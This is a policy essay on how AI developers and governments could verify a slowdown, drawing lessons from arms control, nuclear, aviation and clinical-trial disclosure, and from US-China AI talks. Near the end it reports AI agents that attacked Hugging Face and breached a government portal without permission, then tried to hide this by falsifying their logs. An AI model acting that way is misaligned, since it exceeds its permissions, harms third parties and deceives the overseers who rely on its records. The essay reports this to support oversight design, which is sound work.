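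In February 2022 Ukraine invoked a procedure in the Vienna Document under which a state must explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Russia didn't answer and invaded on 24 February. Its silence was a warning, but the Vienna Document didn't require anyone to act on it.

If an AI agreement required notice of large training runs, developers could likewise avoid giving it by splitting or relabeling their runs. An evaluator would therefore need to see smaller runs as well, even if developers didn't have to announce them in advance.

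### Inspectors in private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match for AI because many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary commercial uses. It binds governments, which must pass laws making their companies comply. Companies report their production of listed chemicals to their own government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For the more sensitive industrial chemicals, governments must also declare each year's planned production at least 60 days before the year starts, and any later additions at least five days before the work begins.

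In a normal year, OPCW inspectors visit about 240 of the nearly 5,000 industrial sites open to them. That averages about one visit per site every 20 years, though inspectors go more often to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. Inspectors must protect trade secrets, and a company can cover equipment or restrict access to parts of a plant if it shows in another way that it is complying. Chemical companies helped design these rules and have operated under them for almost 30 years, which is good evidence that competitors can tolerate outside inspection of commercial sites.

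By July 2023, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. It has been less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but amended its declaration more than a dozen times as inspectors found gaps. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017. In March 2018, attackers used another nerve agent, Novichok, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, whose declared stockpile the OPCW had certified as destroyed about five months earlier.

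Under the convention, any member with such suspicions can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing, or that the accused would retaliate with its own demands. AI developers would face similar pressures, so an evaluator should be able to start an investigation without waiting for one developer to accuse another.

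### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and signed it, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

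In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and many outside scientists found the official story plausible. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

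From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention sent each other yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. For decades, fewer than half usually took part, and the Soviet reports left out the country's biological weapons program. Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that the system would not detect cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

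### Why arms control is rare

The American objection of 2001 is an example of a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors who can see whether a state is arming can also see how to attack it. This, they argue, is why agreements are rare even though arms races are expensive and inspections could prove that a state isn't arming.

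In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Leaving out the small amount of discounting between one period and the next, a deal deters cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for keeping to the deal, which a cheater loses if its attempt succeeds or the other side notices it. G is what a cheater would gain by becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying.

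Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1. If G is 20, the other side needs only a 12.5% chance of noticing an attempt. If G is 40, it needs 62.5%. Sometimes satellites and spies can provide that chance. If they can't, the state has to open up, and the more it opens up, the more its rival learns about its weaknesses. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If that level corresponds to a 50% chance of detection, an agreement is possible when G is 20 but not when it is 40.

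An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

Their historical evidence comes from three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

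Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding something, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

The third case shows that better design can help. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty abolishing the two countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles opened far fewer sites to inspection. At one Soviet factory, which also made permitted missiles, the Americans used a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing details of the permitted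 ones. By 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power and wanted to cut military spending, so the new inspections may not fully explain the agreement.

### What would the danger be for a company?

The danger for an AI developer is that a rival learns enough from the exchange to overtake it or take its customers, not that the rival attacks its data centres. As in arms control, an agreement requires rivals to have enough information to deter a breach, but not so much that one of them would do better to use it and start racing.

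How hard it is to verify an activity without exposing secrets depends on where the secrets are. Coe and Vaynman contrast making the material for nuclear weapons, which requires a few large plants, with building the weapon itself, which a small team can do quickly and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. A large pretraining run is like making the material, because an evaluator can confirm it from chips and electricity without learning much about the method. Small experiments are like building the weapon, because an evaluator has to read code and interview researchers to find them, and the code contains secrets, much as Saddam's palaces did.

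A leak between companies is also harder to undo. A state can move its missiles after the inspectors have left, but a company can't make a rival forget a training method. On the other hand, a company can sue over stolen secrets, and losing a lead is less frightening than losing a war. Developers should therefore be willing to reveal more than governments would, provided the information doesn't reach their competitors.

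Coe and Vaynman think that a neutral third party could in principle eliminate the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust it. Iraq had reason to distrust inspectors because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. An evaluator whose owner also does business with one of the developers would raise a milder version of the same doubt.

Gan counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring a pause in AI development, not the harm that openness itself could do. If that harm is large, an agreement would stop being worthwhile earlier than Gan's dates suggest.

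### Where the comparison fails

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology matter for arms control: how easily inspectors can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread. Missiles have no civilian use and can carry identification numbers, but the same AI chip can train a dangerous model and then answer customers' questions. AI compute is also deeply integrated into both the economy and the military.

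Engineers may be able to make the uses easier to tell apart. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of groups of, for example, 128 chips. The connection would be fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run across many groups. The chips could still generate training data or practise tasks for reinforcement learning, so the limit would restrict pretraining more than the methods developers increasingly rely on.

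Counting is also less informative for compute than for warheads. A warhead that Russia declared in 2011 was about as destructive in 2022, whereas the same compute yields more capability each year. Copying a method leaves the original in place, so no inventory would show that it had spread.

Unlike arms-control treaties, many of the AI proposals begin with companies, which can't authorise searches, compel newcomers to join or bind the next owner of a rival. The Chemical Weapons Convention solved this by making governments responsible for their companies. But if companies under one government make a lawful agreement, a court can order one of them to let the inspectors back in, an option the United States and Russia lacked.

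### What developers could copy

The most useful feature of these agreements is notice of planned events. A developer could notify an evaluator 30 days before starting any training run above an agreed size, giving the expected dates, the chips it will use and the earlier model it will build on. Each run would get a number, as each missile did under New START. The evaluator wouldn't share the dates with rival developers, because that could break competition law, but would tell them if a developer had failed to give notice.

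Requiring developers to give notice of large runs would make a breach much easier to recognise, because any large run without a matching notice would be a breach, whatever its purpose. Otherwise, an evaluator who found 50,000 busy chips would have to work out what they were doing and whether the developer was allowed to do it. A developer that changed its plans would also leave a dated record of the change.

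An evaluator can also cross-check a developer's declared runs against cloud providers' bills, much as each country could check the other's database against its own satellite images. As at the missile bases, the developer should have to state its figures for every run before learning which one the evaluator has chosen to check.

Other parts of New START would need to change for an agreement among AI developers. Updates every six months were frequent enough for missiles that take years to build. The leading American developers may be only a few months apart, so they would need to report at least monthly. Russia could also stop the joint commission from working by refusing to meet. A body for AI developers should be able to meet and make rulings without the company under suspicion present, and should treat a missed inspection as a breach after a fixed number of days.

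## What do competitors in nuclear power, aviation and medicines share?

Nuclear operators, airlines and drug companies resemble AI developers more than rival states do, because they are businesses that governments can regulate. Companies in all three industries now share information they once kept to themselves, and disasters prompted much of this sharing.

### Nuclear power: a rating for every plant

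In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, tightened its rules. Within the year, the industry founded its own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

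Members send INPO operating data every month and report mishaps and equipment failures, the most urgent within six working days. INPO looks for patterns and warns the other members, who must act on its most serious recommendations.

INPO also evaluates each plant about every two years. For a full peer review, 18 to 25 specialists examine areas such as maintenance and fire protection, and watch the operators handle a simulated emergency. Some of these specialists work for other power companies. INPO expected those companies to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. INPO gives each plant a score from 1 to 5 and reports its findings to the company's chief executive.

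The public doesn't see these scores, and INPO doesn't show members the details of one another's evaluations. But at a closed session each year, it shows the chief executives a ranking of the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A bad evaluation can also raise a company's premiums, because INPO sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer. If a company still won't fix a serious problem, INPO can go to the company's board and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership.

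*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) argues that companies accept this partly because an accident at one plant hurts them all. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, every reactor owner must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor.

They also have the backing of a regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the chief executive soon left. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that the company hasn't reported, it makes sure the NRC is told.

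American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. INPO also reports far fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but over the same period the NRC became stricter and electricity markets began to reward companies for keeping their plants running. Every American plant joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. INPO has missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

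### Fukushima and the limits of peer review

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to extend peer reviews to other countries. INPO runs one of its four regional centres. No world regulator backs WANO, so its influence depends heavily on national authorities. According to the NRC report, American export controls have also limited what INPO can share with WANO in recent years.

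The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, nearly three times the height the plant could withstand. TEPCO gave this estimate to the Japanese regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

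WANO's reviews had mostly covered how people ran a plant, not whether its design could survive a flood. The Japanese regulator might have forced TEPCO to act sooner, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. TEPCO had admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records, so the regulator had reason not to rely on its word. WANO later added plant design to its reviews and made them more frequent.

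An AI evaluator whose contract covers only misbehaviour by models could similarly do its job well and still miss a secret training run.

### Aviation: reports without names

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning everyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

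The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report hazards, including their own mistakes. NASA receives the reports instead of the FAA because people say more to an agency that can't punish them. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, alert whoever can fix the hazard, and publish a selection of the reports.

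The FAA also offers limited immunity to people who report incidents. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot did so unintentionally and meets certain other conditions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists two of them: the pilot must have reported the incident within ten days, and the FAA must not have found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

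ASRS now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The reports have contributed to several changes, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The number of reports can't measure safety either, because it may rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when people become more willing to report.

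Airlines also pool data from flight recorders and safety reports through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data without the airlines' names. The programme began with seven airlines in 2007 and now includes more than 220 aircraft operators, according to ASIAS. Each can compare its safety record with an industry average.

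*Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that membership costs little. Membership also gives an airline information it couldn't get alone. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in 200,000 flights. An airline with 50,000 flights a year would encounter it about once every four years and might dismiss it as a fluke. A group with ten million flights a year would see it about 50 times in that year.

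The fatal accident rate in American commercial aviation fell by 83% in the decade before ASIAS began, so ASIAS can't have caused that fall. Fatal airline accidents remained rare afterwards, but better equipment and training could also explain this. The evidence that ASIAS helps with particular hazards is more direct. For example, its analysis of cockpit warnings that an aircraft was too close to the ground led to three new safety measures.

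Even good data can go unused. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators searched records the FAA already had and found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. The FAA had not acted on this information.

### Medicines: side effects and unfinished research

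If an American drug company learns of a serious and unexpected side effect of a drug on sale, it must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days. Doctors and patients can also report side effects, but don't have to. The FDA publishes the data without patients' names, so competitors can see them.

These reports are good at revealing rare and unusual harms but much worse at showing whether a drug makes a common illness more common, because many people never report and nobody knows how many patients would have fallen ill anyway. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because a controlled trial, rather than a count of reports, showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

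Clinical trial registration is the closest existing case to disclosing unfinished commercial research. Under a 2007 American law, the sponsor of a trial must enter it in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, soon after enrolling the first patient. The entry includes what the sponsor is testing, how many people it will enroll, what it will measure, and when it expects to finish. The sponsor must post the results within a year of completing the trial. The law exempts the earliest trials in people and lets companies delay posting results while they seek approval for a new product.

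The main purpose of the disclosure law for drug trials is to stop companies from hiding failures. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA had approved. Before the law applied, 29 trials did not have positive results. Ten of these remained unpublished, and seven appeared in journals with a misleading interpretation. All six such trials under the law were published, only one of them with a misleading interpretation. The share of all trials with results in the registry rose from 10% to 100%.

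Companies had a strong reason to comply in these cases because they wanted the FDA to approve the drugs. Compliance has been much lower across all the trials the law covers.

| Period | What researchers or officials counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before a clearer rule took effect in 2017 | Trials that complied with the law | About 20% |
| September 2019 | Trials that reported within a year | 41% |
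| Early 2026 | Trials with any results submitted, even late | 70% |

The first figure comes from *The TrialsTracker* (2016), and the second from research by DeVito and colleagues, cited in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*. The third comes from the FDA (2026), which found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered. The last two figures measure different things, so the real improvement since 2019 is smaller than it looks. About 64% of the trials in the 2019 data had reported by then, including those that reported late.

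Most of the improvement also came before the FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021. The clearer rule probably helped, and public pressure may have too. Researchers at the University of Oxford run a public list of overdue trials because the FDA doesn't track compliance publicly (Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*).

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not collected any by April 2026, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. By then it had sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and only eight formal ones, Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* reports. It sent two more in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

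Formal notices seem to work on the companies that receive them. The first recipient, Acceleron, posted its missing results after the FDA threatened a fine, and Ocugen did the same within 30 days of a similar warning.

A randomised experiment provides better evidence that even gentle pressure helps. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* found that 24% of trials whose investigators were emailed reminders had results in the registry six months later, compared with 14% of trials whose investigators got no reminder. Compliance can be very low without a legal duty. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found no results for about 90% of the universities' completed trials, almost none of which were covered by the American law.

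A 70% compliance rate is useful to doctors because each result helps them judge a treatment, but it would be far too low for an agreement to slow. If each of five developers had an independent 70% chance of reporting, all five would report only about 17% of the time.

### Hazards and pace

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies or staff report | Operating data, mishaps and access for peer reviews | Mistakes, hazards and flight data | Side effects, trial plans and results |
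| Who receives it | INPO or WANO | NASA or MITRE | The FDA and a public registry |
| Who can see it | Members see general lessons, and chief executives and the insurer see evaluations | The public sees some anonymous reports, and members see pooled flight data | Anyone |
| Why they take part | Shared reputation, insurance and a strong regulator | Limited immunity and useful comparisons | Legal duty and the need for approval |
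| Evidence of effect | Large improvement, but no comparison group | Fixes for particular hazards | More trial results, but many still missing |
| What rivals learn about the next product | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | When a trial starts and should finish |

Nuclear operators and airlines share information about hazards but very little about how fast they are developing anything new. If a nuclear operator warns others about a faulty valve, it loses almost nothing, and it gains if the warning prevents an accident that would have damaged the whole industry. A company that reveals when its next product will be ready gives its rivals a chance to get ahead.

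INPO expects members not to use its information for competitive advantage, and members don't exchange power-market data. The American exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats also excludes competitive plans. The case of the carmakers accused of agreeing to delay pollution controls shows how working together on a hazard can turn into coordinating the pace of development.

AI developers can't as easily share safety information without revealing their capabilities. A report about a faulty valve reveals nothing about the next reactor, but when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it also revealed some of what those agents could do. Developers may therefore hesitate to share even warnings about hazards, which are the main subject of the exchange at the Frontier Model Forum.

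Anonymity makes people and airlines more willing to share information, but it would defeat the purpose of an agreement to slow. An airline can learn from a near miss without knowing whose aircraft was involved, but a developer that has slowed needs to know which of its rivals have done the same.

Trial registration reveals something about a company's pace. Companies can tolerate this because they usually patent a drug before they test it on people, so a rival that sees the registry entry can't just copy the drug. AI developers rely much more on secrecy to protect their training methods. Registration also doesn't require anyone to slow down, and a company that learns a rival's trial will finish soon may hurry its own.

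The law's provision for late results could still be useful. If AI developers gave an evaluator advance notice of their large training runs, the evaluator could publish each notice once the model was released. Outsiders could then check the evaluator's work.

### Do AI developers have a common reputation or a strong regulator?

An accident at one nuclear plant can lead governments to close others, as Germany did when it shut eight reactors after Fukushima. AI developers have not yet faced anything comparable. Four months after the Hugging Face attack, investors briefly valued OpenAI's rival Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. A developer may even gain from another's accident, because customers can switch to a model they consider safer.

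There are signs that this could change. Amodei gave an attack by another company's agents as one reason for slowing his own company, and the subscribers in *Buist* sued four developers together. A more serious incident might lead governments to restrict every frontier developer, as Three Mile Island led to stricter rules for all reactors. But if developers waited for such an incident, they would be building their exchange too late to help prevent it.

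AI developers also face much weaker regulators. The NRC can close a reactor, the FAA can ground an airline, and the FDA can keep a drug off the market. No American agency has comparable power to stop a dangerous training run. California and New York require reports, and the White House Accord is voluntary. The European Commission can at least order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

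Congress could give developers a stronger common interest by making all of them help pay for the damage when one causes a catastrophe, as reactor owners must. Each would then have a financial reason to want rivals to accept inspections and share warnings. They would have less reason to disclose their pace unless their payments depended on that pace, for example if a developer owed more when an evaluator found that its models were improving faster than its safeguards.

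## Could American and Chinese developers disclose to each other?

Congress could make American developers, but not Chinese ones, pay for one another's accidents. An exchange with Chinese developers would have to build on what the two governments have agreed to, which so far is a series of talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

### What the governments have agreed

The talks began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

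Their statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese version kept "AI".

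Neither statement mentions training runs or compute, and neither defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

The dialogue could cover more than the channel. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed three likely topics, which did not include limits on training. The first was how to grade AI risks. The second was which incidents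 to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. The third was how to involve more countries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks together and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United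 Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The talks are vulnerable to trade disputes because they run alongside trade negotiations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. New START's data exchange collapsed over the war in Ukraine, and a dispute over chips could end this one in the same way.

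### What each country's law restricts

Companies could try to exchange information without waiting for their governments, but laws in both countries limit what they can say.

| Rule | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| US Export Administration Regulations | Sending controlled goods, software or technology abroad without a licence, or sharing the technology with foreign nationals in the United States |
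| US Entity List | Sending almost any American goods or technology to the listed organisations without a licence |
| China's Data Security Law (2021) | Sending "important data" abroad without an official security assessment, or giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval |
| China's State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | Revealing anything that officials classify, which can include science and technology |
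| China's Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Illegally obtaining or providing documents and data that bear on national security for foreign organisations |
| China's technology export catalogue | Exporting listed technologies without a licence, including some AI technologies |

American export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Chip designs clearly qualify, and training code might. The start date of a training run or its total FLOP probably doesn't, because neither would help a rival build anything. The rules also generally exempt published information. A developer therefore takes less risk by publishing a figure than by telling one rival in private, as is also the case under competition law.

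The Commerce Department can also quickly change what a company may share. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, and the company took the model offline the same day. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, explained in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that such restrictions can apply to foreign nationals inside the United States. An evaluator with a Chinese employee in California could therefore need an export licence to show that employee a controlled record. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that government action made two leading American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month.

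Chinese law has broader categories, and officials decide what falls into them. A developer in Beijing that wanted to tell Anthropic how many chips it was using could not rule out that the figure was "important data" or a state secret. In practice, it would have to ask its government first.

### Why honest records could be used against a developer

The records that would prove a Chinese developer had slowed could also expose it to American sanctions. A full list of its chips would show whether it had smuggled any. Cloud bills would show which foreign data centres it rented from, while the American government is trying to bar Chinese customers from them. A log of its training data could reveal that it had distilled American models. American officials and developers accuse Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's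 Rise As AI Superpower*.

The governments could borrow a solution from American aviation, where pilots who report their own mistakes get limited immunity. The US government could promise not to use declared chip counts to enforce export controls. Chinese developers would have reason to doubt this promise, and members of Congress who want to punish distillation would probably object to it.

Each side would also assume that anything it told a foreign company would reach that company's government. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that it is safe to assume China's military and intelligence services will use whatever Chinese companies develop that is useful to them. Chinese law also requires companies to assist intelligence work. Chinese developers have similar reason for suspicion because the US Defense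 Department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Anthropic also lobbies to restrict Chinese developers' compute, and it would be among the companies asking them for their compute figures.

### Slowing together while one side stays ahead

Amodei doesn't insist that democracies agree on limits before their governments approach China. In November he described the third step of his plan as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" because he thinks a leader can safely slow down only if nobody is about to overtake it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

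The weakness of this plan is that it offers China little. Beijing would have to let others check its developers, slow them down and accept that its rival would stay ahead, and it still wouldn't get the chips. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in response to Amodei's September essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's demand that China participate fully in the discussions suggests another objection, which is that if democracies settled the limits first, China would have to accept or reject rules it had no part in writing.

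Some Western critics agree with part of this. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that an engineered disease or an AI system that escaped human control would not stop at the coalition's borders. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an American policy meant to prevent the misuse of AI turned into an effort to slow China.

The Trump administration objects to slowing for the opposite reason. Trump has said "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent has said "we must stay ahead", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. But Trump also says the United States leads "by a lot". If he is right, American developers could slow for some months without losing first place, which weakens the argument against slowing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence makes him more willing to hold talks. After Shenzhen, Trump said he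 and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

Researchers in both countries have supported limits that each side can check. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on governments to register training runs above a certain size. They said that no AI system should be able to improve itself without human approval. More recently, IFP recommended that the United States use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two sides define urgent safety concerns and share research.

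### What each side can already see

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and test the models. American developers can measure these models' capabilities more thoroughly than they can measure one another's. Chinese companies also publish technical reports, some of which give enough detail to calculate training compute.

DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from December 2024, is a good example. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

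6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The report also says the training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. That comes to about 57 days if the chips ran without a break.

But a rival could learn all this only after the run was over. DeepSeek stated that its cost figures left out earlier research and experiments, which a developer could continue during a slowdown. It also did not say in the report when its next large run would start. Companies can also stop publishing weights at any time. Alibaba has released many open models, but in 2025 it did not release the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max.

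Chinese developers can read Anthropic's prospectus, OpenAI's perplexity scores and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, though they can't download the weights of the leading American models. They probably know more about Anthropic's rate of progress than Anthropic knows about that of DeepSeek, which is privately owned and publishes no accounts.

Estimates of the gap between the two countries rely mainly on released models. Amodei puts the leading American companies at most six to twelve months ahead in most cases. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The Korea Times reports that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. China is further behind in hardware, and Bessent thinks its chip industry is "probably many years behind".

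The true gap between American and Chinese developers could be wider or narrower than the gap between their released models, because both sides have unreleased ones. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, which is more than half of the average gap Epoch AI estimates. If a follower is closer than it appears, there is less time to detect a breach.

### Three places to start

The following three schemes go through governments, which can authorise disclosures that companies can't make on their own.

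| Scheme | What it would reveal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That an AI system has caused harm or escaped control | Neither side may believe the other's explanation |
| Notices of very large training runs | When a big run will start and how much compute it will use | China has little reason to agree without getting something in return |
| National evaluators with a shared test | Whether a country's models have passed a dangerous threshold | Each evaluator answers to its own government |

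**Incident notices** are the closest to happening. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for a notice is an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. This has already happened between allies, when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal.

Triolo says that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments must then agree on which incidents to share. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025. The deadlines are longer in California (15 days) and New York (72 hours).

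Even a rule that requires fast disclosure can't help until the developer knows what has happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that they were probably responsible.

Suppose such agents had attacked a Chinese power company. Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident, but it would say the same if the attack were deliberate. Beijing would want evidence, most obviously the agents' logs. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, so an honest government might unknowingly pass on false ones. The two countries would do better to agree in advance on which records developers must store where their agents can't change them.

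A notice could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not show whether either country was slowing. It would also reveal some of what the agents could do. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

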